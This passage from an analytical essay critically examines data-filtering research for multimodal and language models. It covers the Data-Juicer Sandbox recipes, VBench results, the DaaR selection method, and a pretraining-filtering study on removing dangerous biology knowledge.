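The team also tried combining filters with different strengths. For image-to-text, they grouped the filters by how closely their statistics correlated and took the best from each group: action words, NSFW score and phrase grounding. For video, they grouped the VBench measures instead and chose filters for motion, duration and aesthetics. Both sets of combinations reduced performance. *FineVision* found something similar when it required samples to pass all four of its quality scores. Training on the full dataset still gave the best result.

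Chen and colleagues don't establish why combinations fail. Each added filter narrows the range of examples, and a sample that is excellent by one measure may be poor by another. Luck could also play a part, because a filter that ranked first partly by chance will tend to do worse when used again. The team does report that filters that do better individually tend to produce better combinations, so they recommend starting with the strongest. But each combination needs its own test, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of filters.

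## Do the results show that data quality is a main lever on model behaviour?

The Sandbox's small runs are worth doing only if the recipes they find also work in larger training runs. In the Sandbox paper, Chen and colleagues tested this for all the tasks they studied, and their recipes performed better each time. The gains are mostly modest, and only the video experiment lets us compare the effect of new data with the effect of changes to training.

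### Recipes in larger training runs

For the image-to-text task, the team used the best filter combination from the small runs. The resulting pool, apparently of captions with few action words and low language scores, had 159,000 samples. They pre-trained MGM-2B, the 2-billion-parameter Mini-Gemini, on four passes through this pool and compared it with a model pre-trained on one pass through all 1,226,000 samples. Both models then received the same fine-tuning.

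| Benchmark | All data, once | Chosen pool, four times | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (perception and reasoning) | 59.2 | 62.08 | +4.9 |
| MMBench-CN (the same in Chinese) | 51.6 | 52.32 | +1.4 |
| MME, perception | 1,334 | 1,323.37 | −0.8 |
| MME, cognition | 302 | 311.07 | +3.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 2.12% is the mean of the last column. The formula in its appendix instead adds up the raw scores and compares the totals, which would give a gain of only about 0.1% because the MME perception scores are by far the largest. The mean is the more sensible choice here, but the mismatch leaves it unclear how the team calculated the percentages for single filters.

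The chosen pool holds 13% of the distinct samples, and four passes through it take about half the pre-training compute. So most of the original dataset added little for this model. It is harder to say how much the choice of samples mattered, because the comparison has no third model trained on four passes through 159,000 random samples. A random pool might have done nearly as well.

The recipe also fits poorly with the usual idea of clean data. Ordinary cleaning removes text whose language a classifier can't identify with confidence, but this recipe seems to prefer such text. The pool can be called "high quality" only in the sense that models trained on it score well.

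Chen and colleagues also tested whether it is better to repeat good data or add weaker data. For image-to-text, six passes through the best pool beat runs on a larger, less strictly filtered pool and on the original data, even though those runs used more computation, equivalent to eight passes. For video, training on 40,000 chosen clips for up to ten passes stayed ahead throughout of single passes through up to 400,000 less strictly filtered clips. The experiment stopped at ten passes, so it doesn't show when repetition starts to do harm.

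The CLIP recipe kept its advantage when the team moved to a version of the model that needs 2.8 times as much computation per sample. For captioning, they used the 1-billion-parameter InternVL-2.0 to search for recipes, then applied the best three to models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters. All three beat the random pool at every size. This is the widest range of model sizes in the paper, but the paper shows the results only as a graph, and the best single filter had improved the smallest model by just 0.76%.

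Chen and colleagues see "clear scaling law behaviors" in the CLIP and captioning results, meaning that performance follows a regular formula as models or computing budgets grow. Four model sizes are few for such a claim. Chen and colleagues also call the CLIP pattern exponential in the main text and a power law in the appendix, and they report no fitted formula for either.

### Independent evidence on small runs

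The two studies of language models from the previous section report similar results for small runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that small runs correctly predict which of two datasets is better about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that with ordinary learning rates, the rankings from small and large models have a correlation below 0.75, which they consider poor, but a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to getting roughly 78% of pairs right. With very low learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models that Wang and colleagues tried, which corresponds to roughly 88% of pairs.

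The studies differ in what they count as the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues trained the large models with settings fixed by model size, whatever the dataset. Wang and colleagues tuned the large model separately for each dataset, as a company would before an expensive run, and needed more than 20,000 training runs to do it. In their experiments, a team that took only the top few datasets from ordinary small runs could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given. (Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.)

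Magnusson and colleagues also explain that small runs predict some benchmarks better because scores on them differ widely between datasets but little between repeated runs. By that standard, the Sandbox's CLIP similarity filter is a good candidate for transfer because its effect was large. The image-to-text filters are poor candidates because their results varied a lot between runs.

Noise affects the large runs too. For some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied between reruns, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. The MGM-2B table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs, so its smaller differences could be due to chance.

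Neither study covers repeated data. Wang and colleagues trained for a single pass and list repetition as an open problem, because a small sample of a dataset doesn't reproduce the repetition in a full run. The Sandbox's best image-to-text and video recipes both rely on several passes over the data.

### Data and training changes in the video result

The Sandbox's best-known result is first place on the video benchmark VBench on 23 September 2024. The team started from T2V-Turbo, which learns by distillation from a teacher model, VideoCrafter-2.0, while two reward models score the videos it generates. They then made five cumulative changes.

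| Version | Total | Video quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-Turbo | 81.01 | 82.57 | 74.76 |
| New data pool | 81.84 | 83.40 | 75.60 |
| Training starts from T2V-Turbo's weights | 81.82 | 83.47 | 75.19 |
| T2V-Turbo replaces the teacher | 79.16 | 79.48 | 77.92 |
| Training also compares output with real videos | 82.10 | 83.14 | 77.93 |
| More data, new teacher, weaker rewards | 82.53 | 83.38 | 79.13 |

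The new data pool contained 147,000 clips with low NSFW scores and a high match between frames and text. It raised the total VBench score by 0.83 points, just over half of the final gain of 1.52. But that share depends on VBench's weighting, which counts video quality four times as heavily as how well the video follows the prompt. If both counted equally, the new pool would account for about a third of the gain. Nearly all the later improvement was in following the prompt, and it came while the team was changing the training method.

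The 0.83 points also don't isolate the effect of filtering, because T2V-Turbo had learned from WebVid, a different video collection, so the swap changed both the source of the clips and their selection. Training on a random pool from the new source would have separated the two effects. The last step has the same problem, because it added 228,000 clips and changed the training at the same time.

The model led the runner-up, Runway's Gen-3, by 0.21 points. Gen-3 made better-looking videos (84.11 for quality) but followed prompts less well (75.17). The ranking is now more than two years old and does not show how the model compares with current video generators.

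Chen and colleagues also estimate that VEnhancer, the third-placed system, took at least 22 times as much training compute as their model, which also builds on VideoCrafter-2.0. They present this as evidence of data efficiency. By their own figures, however, VEnhancer may have trained on fewer samples (at least 350,000, against 640,000). It used more compute because it works on larger videos at a higher frame rate, which takes about 40 times as much compute per sample.

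### Choosing data for language models

The Sandbox experiments are all multimodal, but Li and Daoyuan Chen also studied text-only models in *Diversity as a Reward* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines how to choose fine-tuning data when nobody has labelled it by subject. Its method, DaaR, uses the model being fine-tuned to select the data.

1. The model writes 30 example texts for each of four domains: common sense, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It rejects any new text that is too similar to an earlier one. The average of a domain's texts, in the model's internal number format, serves as the domain's centre.
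2. Each real sample gets the label of the nearest centre.
3. A small network attached to an early layer of the model learns to predict these labels. It reached 92.7% accuracy on held-out samples.
4. A second small network learns to predict how uncertain the first one is about a sample.
5. The model trains on the 20% of samples with the highest predicted uncertainty.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted labels,

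H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the sample belongs to domain k. A sample that the network places in mathematics with probability 0.97, and in each other domain with 0.01, has an entropy of 0.17. One that it splits 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 1.19. A mathematics problem solved by writing a program might look like the second.

Ling and colleagues call this diversity, but the score describes each sample separately. A thousand near-copies of the same ambiguous problem would all score highly, and the selection step would not remove them.

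They drew 10,000 samples from each of four public datasets, removed the labels and had each method choose 8,000 of the 40,000. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.86 | 41.47 | 44.64 |
| Random 8,000 | 37.27 | 53.02 | 52.65 |
| Chosen by ChatGPT's quality scores | 36.34 | 52.24 | 52.07 |
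| Best earlier selection method | 38.73 | 52.73 | 52.63 |
| DaaR | 38.83 | 53.99 | 53.76 |

DaaR has the highest average for all three models. It beats random selection by about one point on the Qwen models and 1.6 on Llama. The Llama gain comes entirely from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, where the score rose from 24.09 to 37.50. Across the other six benchmarks combined, DaaR does slightly worse than random selection. Its lead over the best earlier method on Llama is 0.10 points (0.14 in the paper's text), which is too small to mean much with only two runs per result.

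The comparison with random selection is more informative about data quality. Every earlier selection method did worse than random on both Qwen models, and selecting by ChatGPT's quality scores did worse on all three models. For the Qwen models, training on 8,000 random samples produced about nine tenths of the improvement over the original model. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the expected answer format. Qwen2's score on MBPP, another coding benchmark, rose from 5 to 52 after training on random samples, and so few examples are unlikely to have taught it that much programming.

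Changing the model affected the average score far more than selecting fine-tuning data did. After training on random samples, Qwen2 averaged almost 16 points more than Llama. The two models also had different pre-training data, so this gap isn't evidence against the importance of data in general.

In an earlier experiment that kept the domain labels, Ling and colleagues sorted samples by how closely they resembled the other domains. Of the three groups reported, Llama did best with the most similar fifth (38.98) and worst with the least similar (37.18). Qwen2 showed the opposite order, scoring 51.07 with the most similar fifth and 54.13 with the least similar. This is some of the best evidence for the team's view that data and models need to be developed together, since the samples that worked best for Llama worked worst for Qwen2. It also suggests that data quality depends on the model being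 trained.

The Data-Juicer 2.0 paper mentions two related projects that Li co-wrote. Chen and colleagues cite MindGYM as an example of creating training questions for models that handle images and text, and ordering the questions by difficulty. Trinity-RFT is a framework for reinforcement fine-tuning.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all these experiments measure capabilities such as answering questions about pictures, writing code, solving mathematics problems or producing videos that match a prompt. A few of the 40 CLIP tests concern fairness, such as how well a model recognises household objects from different parts of the world, but the Sandbox paper reports only the overall average. None of the experiments tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth or produces harmful output. So even the strongest results support only a claim about performance, which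 is narrower than behaviour.

The difference matters when a team chooses data by benchmark score. The pool with the highest NSFW scores ranked first for image-to-text, so the team could select images that a safety filter would remove. High benchmark scores and safety filtering don't always conflict, since the recipe for the VBench model used data with low NSFW scores.

Data-Juicer 2.0 includes some protections, such as filtering out images and videos with high NSFW scores and blurring faces. It can also estimate the age, gender and race of people in videos. A team could use these estimates to check a dataset for balance or to profile the people in it. Chen and colleagues leave a wider range of "data governance and safety considerations" to future work. The Sandbox paper's impact statement refers to many possible consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted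 here", wording that ICML suggests to authors.

Better evidence that data can change safety-relevant behaviour comes from outside the project. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data would stop a model from learning about the subject. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying which documents they filtered out.

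The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strictest version removed all of them, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could be misused. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, where chance is 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably drop.

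The effect was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models protected only by changes made after pre-training. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a system can search the web. The experiment also tested only the models' knowledge, not whether they would refuse a request or answer honestly.

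The choice of data had a large and lasting effect on the models' knowledge of a particular subject. The Sandbox's usual benchmarks would probably not have shown this, because the filtered and unfiltered models had similar general scores. The Sandbox accepts new measures, so a team could add a safety test and rank data pools on both safety and general performance. Chen and colleagues report no such experiment. Li co-wrote a paper on safety, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), but its method protects a model's refusals by freezing some parameters during fine-tuning, regardless of the data.
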